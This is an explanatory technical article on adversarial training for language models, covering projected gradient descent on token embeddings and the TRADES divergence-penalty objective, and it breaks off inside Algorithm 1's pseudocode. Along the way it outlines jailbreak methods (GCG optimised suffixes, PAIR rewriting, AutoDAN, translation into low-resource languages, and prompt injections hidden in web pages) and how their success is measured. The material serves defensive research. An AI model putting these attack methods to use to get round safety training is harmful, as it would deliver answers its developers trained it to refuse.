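# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent and smoothness penalties for language models

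## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and the training problem

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, developers search for altered inputs on which the model fails, then adjust the model to handle them correctly. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers and later applied it to language models, mainly to stop users from extracting answers that developers trained a chat model to refuse. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as still vulnerable to adversarial prompts despite advances in safety training.

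Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a small, damaging change to the numbers that represent an input. A smoothness penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when such a change alters the model's output. TRADES, a training objective from 2019, combines the two.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called the token embedding. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) write the embeddings as the columns of one matrix, one for each token in the vocabulary. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore enters the model as 20 columns of numbers.

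From these columns the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, its estimate of what comes next. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

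Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.051 if that probability is 0.95, 0.511 if it is 0.60, and 2.996 if it is 0.05, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The loss for a whole answer is the sum of its token losses. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change with a slight change in each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

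Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It teaches refusal by making tokens such as "I'm sorry" more probable after a harmful request, and a change in the input can lower that probability.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each possible label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change the label at will by altering the pixels in a carefully chosen way, too faintly for a person to notice. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one demonstration, they altered several correctly classified photographs so that the network labelled each one an ostrich.

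The alteration's direction matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still labelled about half correctly. Adversarial alterations with roughly one-sixteenth the spread of that noise brought accuracy to zero. Many of these altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different data.

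In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight of average size $m$ and adds the results. Changing every input value by $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that raises the sum, increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour photograph may have 150,000 values, so individually invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. In their best-known example, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after such a change. No pixel value moved by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

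The same paper gave early evidence that training on such inputs helps. A digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same size added, and these still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples. Random alterations mostly cancel out and teach the model little, so adversarial training has to search for the damaging ones.

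### How a jailbreak differs

A jailbreak is a prompt altered or framed so that a model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Robey's (2024) thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers both jailbreaks and adversarial images, and Fu and Wang call jailbreak prompts a form of adversarial example. With both jailbreaks and adversarial images, someone chooses an input to make a trained model fail. But they differ in three ways, each of which affects how well a defence built for images can work on text.

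Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a token by a tiny amount, as they can with the brightness of a pixel. An attacker who adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ combinations to choose from, and searching them is slow. In *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one high-end processor to produce a single prompt with their strongest attack. Adversarial training needs fresh attacks throughout, so many researchers instead change the token embeddings, which can shift by any amount. The shifted embeddings generally match no token, as *MIXAT* (2025), a study of combined training methods, points out, so no user could type them. Researchers therefore have to test whether training on them also protects against real jailbreaks.

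Any wrong label may count as a failure for an image classifier, but a person attempting a jailbreak wants a particular kind of answer and gains nothing if the model produces nonsense or rewords its refusal. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affects training, distinguishing an untargeted search for whatever change makes the correct answer least likely from a targeted search for the change that makes one specified harmful answer more likely.

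An altered photograph must still look like the original, otherwise the classifier has made no mistake, but a jailbreak can change a prompt greatly, for example by burying a one-line request in pages of fiction or putting it into another language. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from this that training against small perturbations makes a model smoother, meaning that its output changes little when its input changes little, whereas training against jailbreaks restricts what the model may output, whatever the input. A smoothness penalty belongs with the first kind of training, so using one against jailbreaks relies on the assumption that holding the output steady close to a harmful prompt also helps with prompts that are far from it.

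### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, or change, added to the input. $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For images, $S$ usually contains every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the data. The goal is to find the weights that minimize the average loss when each input has received the allowed perturbation that maximizes its loss.

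The expression inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding $\delta$ while the weights stay fixed. The minimisation outside the brackets is the developer's problem. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, a search such as PGD looks for damaging perturbations, then an ordinary training step updates the weights using the perturbed inputs. The next batch needs a new search because the old perturbations may no longer work on the updated model.

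This formulation gives a clear criterion for success, because if the loss is small for every perturbation in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed. But the guarantee does not cover attacks outside $S$, and it depends on finding the worst perturbation, which a search on a neural network is not guaranteed to do. Mądry and colleagues tested the search by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that other attacks using gradients would do little better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

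To apply the formula to a language model, developers must choose a new set $S$. Xhonneux and colleagues describe two. One contains every string of a given length that an attacker could append to the prompt. The other contains every shift of the token embeddings that moves no single embedding further than $\varepsilon$. They estimated that computing one attack from the appended strings, with an existing training method, took about 128 times as much computation as computing one from the embedding shifts.

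Developers can also change the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and perturbed losses equal weight, and Mądry and colleagues later trained on perturbed inputs alone. TRADES keeps the clean loss and adds a penalty for how far the perturbation moves the model's output.

### KL divergence

That measure is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

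$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Consider a model with only two possible outputs, refusing and complying. On a harmful prompt it refuses with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05. After a perturbation the figures are 0.60 and 0.40. The divergence from clean to perturbed is

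$$0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.60} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.40} = 0.437 - 0.104 = 0.333 \text{ nats}$$

With the two distributions exchanged, it is

$$0.60 \ln \frac{0.60}{0.95} + 0.40 \ln \frac{0.40}{0.05} = -0.276 + 0.832 = 0.556 \text{ nats}$$

The two results differ because the distribution written first supplies the weights. The eightfold increase in the probability of compliance gets a weight of 0.05 when the clean distribution comes first and 0.40 when the perturbed one does. The clean-first divergence can also be the larger of the two. If the perturbation had raised the probability of compliance to 0.99, the clean-first divergence would be 4.18 nats and the reverse 2.91. Anyone comparing two training methods that both use "a KL penalty" should therefore check which direction each one uses.

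A real language model has a distribution over its whole vocabulary at every position in the answer. The sum then has one term per token, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

Unlike cross-entropy, KL divergence needs no correct answer, because it compares two outputs of the model with each other. Developers can therefore compute it on unlabelled prompts, but it does not measure whether either output is safe. Suppose that the clean model complied with a harmful request with probability 0.95 and the perturbed model with probability 0.60. The clean-first divergence would again be 0.333 nats, although the perturbation had made the model safer. A penalty of this kind preserves whatever the model does on the clean prompt, even if it answers a harmful request.

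### Test attacks and the attack success rate

Three families of attack appear in most tests of these defences. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an optimised-suffix attack, uses the target model's gradients to select a string of tokens to follow the request. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a rewriting attack, uses a second language model to reword the request in response to the target's answers. AutoDAN, an evolutionary attack, generates new prompts from human-written jailbreaks. Testing against only one family can be misleading. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG suffixes and found it very resistant to GCG, but its resistance to PAIR improved less.

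The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues use a classifier to decide whether each answer contains the harmful behaviour. An answer counts if the model clearly tried to comply, so code with errors still counts. The classifier agreed with human judgements 93% of the time, compared with 70% for an older approach that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

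An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the choice of judge than on any other factor. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when another language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Neither success rate is verified, since the study had no independent human labels for the answers, but the higher one overstates the danger.

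More attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older chat model from Meta, without a jailbreak, and sampled 100 answers to each. By the stricter judge's count, half of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

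## How the perturbation is found: projected gradient descent on token embeddings

Adversarial training can only teach a model to withstand the perturbations that the inner search finds. On a language model, projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for them by shifting a prompt's token embeddings in several small steps.

### The allowed set

Xhonneux and colleagues define the perturbation as one vector per token. If a prompt has $n$ tokens and each embedding holds $k$ numbers, the perturbation is a list of vectors $\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_n$, with $n \times k$ numbers in all. The model receives $E(v_i) + \delta_i$ in place of $E(v_i)$, the embedding of token $v_i$. The allowed set is

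$$S = \{\, \delta \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times k} : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every token } i \,\}$$

Here $\|\delta_i\|_2$ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A radius means little unless the norm is stated. For example, shifting every number in a 4,096-number embedding by 0.01 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.64, but a norm of 0.01 if we measure it by its largest entry, as is usual for images.

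The radius applies to each token separately, so the search can move every prompt token's embedding by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. It cannot add, delete or reorder tokens, whereas an attacker can add tokens by appending a suffix.

The shifted vectors rarely match a token because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has only 32,000 points in a space of thousands of dimensions. If two embeddings have equal length and are at right angles, the distance between them is about 1.41 times their length, so a search around the first with a radius of one-tenth of the embedding length stays far from the second. The model can still process the shifted vector because its layers only do arithmetic on the numbers they receive.

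Fu and Wang give a theoretical reason why training on such vectors might help against typed prompts. They studied linear transformers, a simplified relative of language models, on regression problems where an attacker alters the last few examples in the input. They proved an upper limit on the error under attack that falls as the radius used in training grows. Chat models are far more complicated, so the proof only makes a similar benefit plausible for them, and experiments are needed to measure its size.

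### The steps of the search

The following pseudocode covers one training step. The word "goal" stands for whatever quantity the search tries to raise.

```
take a batch of prompts x
E ← token embeddings of x
δ ← random vectors, each no longer than ε       # random start

repeat K times:
    q ← goal computed from model(E + δ)         # forward pass
    g ← gradient of q with respect to δ         # backward pass
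    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)                         # step
    for each token i:
        if length(δ_i) > ε:
            δ_i ← ε · δ_i / length(δ_i)         # projection

compute the training loss using E + δ
update the weights once                         # δ stays fixed here
```

In the forward pass, the model takes in the shifted prompt together with a fixed answer, such as a refusal or a harmful reply, and computes the probability of each token in that answer. Because the model does not have to generate text, the calculation stays smooth and has a gradient.

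The backward pass applies the chain rule, as in ordinary training, but continues back to the embeddings. For each entry of $\delta$, it computes the rate at which the goal would rise if that entry increased slightly.

The step then moves $\delta$ in a direction that raises the goal. Xhonneux and colleagues use only the sign of each gradient entry, so every entry moves by the step size $\alpha$. Other researchers divide the gradient by its length. If the gradient is $(3, 0.1)$, a signed step of 0.06 gives $(0.06, 0.06)$, while a normalised step of length 0.06 gives $(0.060, 0.002)$. The signed step moves the second entry as far as the first, though the second hardly affects the goal.

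Projection moves any vector that has left the allowed region to the nearest point in that region. If the region is a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$, this means shortening the vector to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the signed step is 0.06. For simplicity, the perturbation starts at $(0, 0)$. If both gradient entries are positive, the first step leads to $(0.06, 0.06)$. Its length is 0.085, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so the projection leaves it unchanged. If the signs stay the same, the second step reaches $(0.12, 0.12)$, with a length of 0.170. The projection multiplies both numbers by $0.1 / 0.170$ and returns $(0.071, 0.071)$, which is on the edge of the circle of radius $\varepsilon$.

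A third step with the same signs would end at the same point after projection. But if the second gradient entry has turned negative, the step leads to $(0.131, 0.011)$, which projects to $(0.100, 0.008)$. The perturbation has moved along the edge to a more damaging direction, which a search that stopped at the boundary could not do.

The random start is optional for some goals. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers, describes PGD as starting from the unaltered input. With a random start, repeated searches can reach different perturbations.

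### Choosing the radius, the step size and the number of steps

Typical embedding lengths differ between models, so the same radius can be severe in one and negligible in another. A shift of 0.1 is a tenth of an embedding of length 1, but one five-hundredth of an embedding of length 50. Researchers therefore set $\varepsilon$ relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, gives an unusually complete recipe, for the small 2019 model GPT-2 Small:

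$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{rel}} \cdot \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{t \in I} \|E(x_t)\|_2$$

The set $I$ contains the ordinary token positions in the batch, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rel}}$ is 0.05, 0.075 or 0.10. The search leaves one special token unchanged. Every other token gets the same absolute radius, so a token whose embedding has a small norm can change proportionally more than one whose embedding has a large norm.

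Training with a larger radius tends to make a model more resistant to attack but less capable. In Elimadi's runs that gave clean and perturbed text equal weight, the attack raised the loss by 0.494 nats after training at the smallest radius and by 0.362 after training at the largest, compared with 1.642 for a model without adversarial training. The score on a task about ordering years fell from 0.671 without adversarial training to 0.559 at the smallest radius and 0.442 at the largest. Testing only whether the model could work out which person a sentence refers to would have missed this decline, because accuracy on that task stayed above 99% in all of these runs.

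Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same trade-off in seven versions of Gemma, a small chat model from Google, though they varied a second setting along with the radius. The versions ranged from highly resistant but useless to slightly more capable but less resistant than an ordinary model. For their main experiments, they set the radius to 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, they give 0.1 in their description of the experiments but 0.3 in their list of settings for one of the two training methods, so someone repeating that work would need to try both.

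The step size has to suit the radius $\varepsilon$. If the steps are too short, the search may not reach the edge of the allowed region in $K$ steps, and if they are too long, it jumps past good perturbations. Elimadi takes ten normalised steps of $0.25\varepsilon$, for a total of $2.5\varepsilon$. This is slightly more than the region's width of $2\varepsilon$, so a search that starts on the wrong side can still cross it.

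The length of a signed step is harder to judge by eye, because a signed step of size $\alpha$ in an embedding of $k$ numbers has length $\alpha\sqrt{k}$. Xhonneux and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001 for their three larger models. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, each step has length 0.0064, and ten steps cover at most 0.064. Step sizes from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same kind of step and similar embedding widths.

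Elimadi used ten steps, as did Xhonneux and colleagues and the image benchmark. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the compute for the search grows in proportion to $K$. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that setting $K = 10$ multiplies the compute for fine-tuning by about ten.

### Three goals for the search

The pseudocode leaves the goal open, and researchers use at least three. Let $y$ be the right answer to a harmful prompt, here a refusal, and $\hat{y}$ a particular harmful answer. The search can

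- raise the loss on the right answer: $\max_\delta \, -\log p_\theta(y \mid E + \delta)$
- raise the likelihood of the harmful answer: $\max_\delta \, \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E + \delta)$
- raise the divergence from the clean output: $\max_\delta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid E) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid E + \delta)\big)$

These goals can lead to quite different perturbations. Suppose a poorly trained model can refuse, comply or produce nonsense, and three perturbations lie within the radius. The last two columns give the loss on the refusal and the divergence from the clean output, both in nats.

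| Input | Refuse | Comply | Nonsense | Loss on refusal | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Perturbation A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 0.26 |
| Perturbation B | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.14 |
| Perturbation C | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.05 |

A search that raises the loss on the refusal selects A, which mostly replaces refusals with nonsense. A search for the harmful answer selects B. A search for divergence favors any large change, including an improvement, so it selects C, under which the model nearly always refuses. This matters less when the model already refuses reliably, since the largest changes available then mostly reduce refusal.

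Xhonneux and colleagues search for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer more likely, then use it in both parts of their training loss, one that makes the refusal more likely and one that makes the harmful answer less likely. They left running a separate search for each part to future work because it takes more computation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a single 16-step search that makes the safe answer less likely and the harmful one more likely. That search shifts hidden layers as well as the embeddings.

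The search for a perturbation can maximize a different quantity from the one the training loss penalizes, so the search method cannot be inferred from the loss's name. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* trains some of its classifiers with the TRADES loss, whose penalty is a divergence, but finds the perturbations by increasing the cross-entropy on the correct label, so that both losses it compares use the same perturbations. Maximizing the divergence instead requires a random start, because the divergence has zero gradient at the clean input.

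### The cost of discrete and continuous search

Embedding search can be compared with R2D2, the method Mazeika and colleagues used to train a model on GCG suffixes. A gradient approximates the effect of a small change well but the effect of a whole new token poorly, so each GCG step must try hundreds of candidate suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues count five GCG steps per training example in R2D2, each with 513 forward passes.

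They compared R2D2 with two methods of their own, CAT and CAPO. CAT trains on a mix of harmful prompts and ordinary instruction data, while CAPO trains on harmful prompts alone. The totals count each forward pass and each backward pass as one unit.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per adversarial example | 2,565 | 10 | 10 |
| Backward passes per adversarial example | 5 | 10 | 10 |
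| Examples per batch | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Training iterations | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Seconds per batch | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

Xhonneux and colleagues give the reduction in computation over a whole training run as a factor of 299, which matches the comparison between R2D2 and CAPO. Comparing R2D2 with CAT gives a factor of about 708. CAPO has fewer iterations than CAT but needs more passes, because it runs a search for all 64 examples in a batch, while CAT runs one only for the eight harmful prompts in a batch.

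An R2D2 batch takes 490 times as long as a batch in the continuous methods, but it is four times as large. Per example, R2D2 takes about 6.1 seconds and the continuous methods take 0.05, a ratio of about 122. This is close to the ratio of passes per adversarial example, which is about 128. The rest of the time saved over a whole run comes from smaller batches and fewer iterations. These are training schedule choices that don't follow automatically from searching in embedding space.

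He, Lin and colleagues (2026) later found a narrower gap in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They trained language models to classify film reviews and counted the arithmetic operations in each training step. R2D2 needed about 20 times as many as CAT on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but only four to five times as many on two smaller models. Their version of R2D2 keeps and refreshes a pool of earlier attacks, and a classifier produces one label rather than a whole answer, as a chat model does. Continuous search needed fewer operations in every case, but the factor of 299 describes one pair of training set-ups.

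### One-step search

The fastest version of PGD sets $K$ to 1 and takes a single signed step as large as the radius. Goodfellow and colleagues made their adversarial images this way and called the method the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward and one backward pass instead of ten of each.

Xhonneux and colleagues tried a one-step version of CAPO on Gemma. It lowered the success rate of GCG by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. The one-step model looks slightly more resistant and slightly less capable. But the attack test used 40 requests, so the ten-point difference is only four requests, and the researchers ran no attack other than GCG on this model, to save compute.

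Experience with image classifiers suggests caution. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under a multi-step attack collapses to nearly 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy under the one-step attack rises at the same time, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images, so a developer who monitors training with the one-step attack would see what looks like success.

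The cause is the fixed step length. The model can learn to behave well at the one distance where training examples appear but remain vulnerable to smaller perturbations. In one classifier trained at a radius of 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2/255 and was high again for steps of 6/255. A search with several smaller steps can find the weak points between the original input and the full radius.

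The same failure has occurred in a language model. Elimadi trained a model from scratch with one-step perturbations of its embeddings. The model's loss was 1.20 nats under the one-step attack and 24.70 under ten-step PGD. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the model did far worse than chance under the stronger attack. Elimadi then switched to ten-step searches, started from the finished GPT-2 model, and accepted an adversarially trained model only if its losses under the two attacks differed by no more than 0.10 nats, which four of six did.

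Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned an existing chat model for a short time, which may be less prone to this collapse than training from scratch. Their GCG result doesn't establish whether the model collapsed, because the collapse would show most clearly under a multi-step attack on the embeddings. Repeating Elimadi's comparison on a chat model trained with one-step perturbations would test this with little compute.

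### Cheaper searches that keep more of the strength

Several recent methods vary the single step to try to make it safe. SORA starts from a random point and draws a separate step size for every input value, up to a limit that it adjusts during training. Teymourian and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the cosine similarity between the gradient used to build the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed input. Training already computes both gradients, so the signal adds almost no computation. In one run, the similarity began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under one-step attacks visibly diverged from accuracy under multi-step attacks.

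*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the direction of the step and adds a penalty on the squared difference between the outputs before and after it. On small colour photographs, the classifier kept 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding standard set of attacks, and training took 1.42 times the compute of plain FGSM. When the same recipe used the ordinary FGSM step, one of three training runs collapsed, so the penalty and the random start were not enough by themselves to prevent collapse. Both this method and SORA come from work on images, where the inputs and the usual norm differ from those for embeddings.

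Reusing old perturbations also reduces computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which uses adversarial search to split a model's weights into interpretable parts, keeps one set of adversarial variables from batch to batch and improves it by three steps each time. The paper warns that these variables might get stuck during training at values that are no longer damaging, so its evaluation starts afresh on every batch and takes more steps.

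He and colleagues kept the number of steps but ran the search on a smaller model. In their setting, eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the training computation. They removed the least important quarter of the neurons in part of the network, searched for perturbations on this smaller copy, and applied them to the full model. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this cut the computation per training step by about 20%, but GCG suffixes then caused the trained classifier to mislabel 33% of reviews, up from 26%. With half of the neurons removed, the share rose to 89%. Removing a quarter at random raised it to 95%, so the method depends on identifying the neurons that matter to the attack.

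Discrete search can also take less compute if it is run on one model and the results are used to train another. *SecPO* (2026) applies this to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system reads. The researchers generated injections while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reused them to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the same training loss as an earlier defence, one strong attack's success rate on Qwen fell from 93.7% to 60.9%. On Llama, where the search had targeted the model being trained, it fell from 89.1% to 29.2%. The two models differ in other ways, but a smaller gain on Qwen would be expected if some of the injections exploited weaknesses specific to Llama.

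## The TRADES objective: clean loss plus a divergence penalty

A search such as PGD finds a damaging perturbation, and the training loss determines what the model learns from it. Plain adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, computes the ordinary loss only on the perturbed input. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed TRADES as an alternative in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its penalty weight, β, controls how much accuracy on clean inputs a developer gives up for robustness, meaning correct outputs under attack.

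### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues begin with a classifier that has two labels, +1 and −1. It computes a score $f(x)$ for each input and answers with the score's sign. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. The analysis uses three error rates:

- The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation.
- The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary.
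- The robust error is the share for which at least one allowed perturbation, including no change at all, leads to a wrong answer.

They are related by

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Suppose that each input is a single number, the classifier answers +1 for every number above zero, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If the correct label of the input 0.05 is +1, the classifier gets it right, but an attacker can subtract 0.1 and move the input to −0.05, where the answer is wrong. This input adds to the boundary error. An input of 0.30 with the same label adds to neither kind of error because the attacker cannot move it below zero. An input of −0.05 with the correct label +1 adds to the natural error because the classifier is wrong without any attack. The classifier cannot be both right and wrong about the same clean input, so no input counts toward both errors, and their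 sum is exactly the robust error.

TRADES has one loss term for natural error and one for boundary error. Reducing natural error requires learning the correct labels, but a developer can reduce boundary error without knowing the labels, because this requires only moving the decision boundary away from the data.

### A case in which the two errors conflict

Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example in which lowering one error raises the other. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating correct labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ there are ten strips, five for each label. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, gives every strip its correct label. A constant classifier outputs +1 everywhere.

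| | Bayes-optimal classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

Every input lies within 0.1 of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can make the Bayes-optimal classifier fail every time. The constant classifier gets half the inputs wrong, but no perturbation changes its prediction, so it has the lower robust error even though it has learned nothing about the data.

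In this example, the attacker moves an input to a point where the other label is correct. An adversarial photograph normally still shows the same object, so the example proves that a conflict is possible, but not that one exists for photographs. The same conflict would arise in a language model if a harmless prompt and a harmful one lay within $\varepsilon$ of each other. A model that responded identically to both would either refuse the harmless prompt or answer the harmful one.

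### From error counts to a trainable loss

Gradient descent cannot minimise these error rates directly. A slight change in the weights usually leaves the number of wrong answers the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues replace the error count with a surrogate loss $\varphi$, which is large when the answer is wrong and has a useful gradient. One example is the logistic loss, $\varphi(a) = \log_2(1 + e^{-a})$, which equals 1 at $a = 0$ and shrinks towards zero as $a$ grows.

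Their main theorem gives an upper bound for the two-label case:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f) - R^*_\varphi\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\, \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \varphi\!\left(\frac{f(x+\delta)\, f(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The left side is the classifier's robust error minus the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. On the right, $R_\varphi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs and $R^*_\varphi$ is its lowest possible value. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into excess error, and for some surrogates it is the identity. The last term bounds the boundary error from above, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the developer chooses.

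The last term works because the product of two scores is positive when their signs match and negative when they differ. Suppose the clean score is 2, $\lambda$ is 1 and a perturbation changes the score to −1. The product is −2 and the logistic loss is 3.07, which is greater than the boundary error of 1. If the perturbation only lowers the score to 1, the answer doesn't change and the boundary error is 0, but the loss is still 0.18. The term is therefore never less than the boundary error, and it also penalizes inputs that come close to the boundary without crossing it.

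The theorem requires a surrogate loss that is never negative, is at least 1 at zero, and is "classification-calibrated", meaning that a score favouring the less probable label always has a higher average loss than the best available score. The logistic loss is classification-calibrated. The theorem holds for any data distribution and practically any classifier, but it concerns averages over the whole distribution, not a finite training set. It also uses the exact worst perturbation, which PGD only approximates.

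Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight if the surrogate loss approaches zero for large positive values. The two sides can then be arbitrarily close for some distributions and classifiers, so no bound that holds for every distribution could be lower in general. The bound can still be loose for a particular dataset. When they tested it on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from threes, the right side exceeded the left by 0.006 to 0.007. The bound was roughly twice the robust error, which was only about 0.006, although they describe the differences as very small.

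### The objective for many labels

The training objective simplifies the bound. It drops $\psi^{-1}$ and relies on the penalty weight to make up for the omission. For problems with more than two labels, it replaces $\varphi$ with cross-entropy. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* and Teymourian and colleagues both describe the penalty as a KL divergence, which gives

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x + \delta)\big) \Big]$$

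The logarithmic term is the clean loss, and the rest is the smoothness penalty. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.

The objective printed in the 2019 paper uses the cross-entropy between the clean and perturbed outputs, while later descriptions use the KL divergence. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output, which measures how uncertain that output is. This entropy does not depend on $\delta$, so both versions have the same worst perturbation. They differ when training updates the weights, because the cross-entropy version also rewards more certain outputs on clean inputs.

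The theorem explains why the objective has two terms and why one of them compares two outputs of the model. Because of these simplifications, however, it does not certify the robustness of a network trained this way. Experiments are needed to measure how well the network resists attack.

### Algorithm 1

Zhang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 alternates between a PGD search and an ordinary weight update. With the KL penalty, its steps are:

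```
for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
    x' ← x + 0.001 · Gaussian noise
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x')) with respect to x'
        x' ← x' + α · sign(g)
        project x' back to within ε of x
    loss ← −log p(y | x) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x'))
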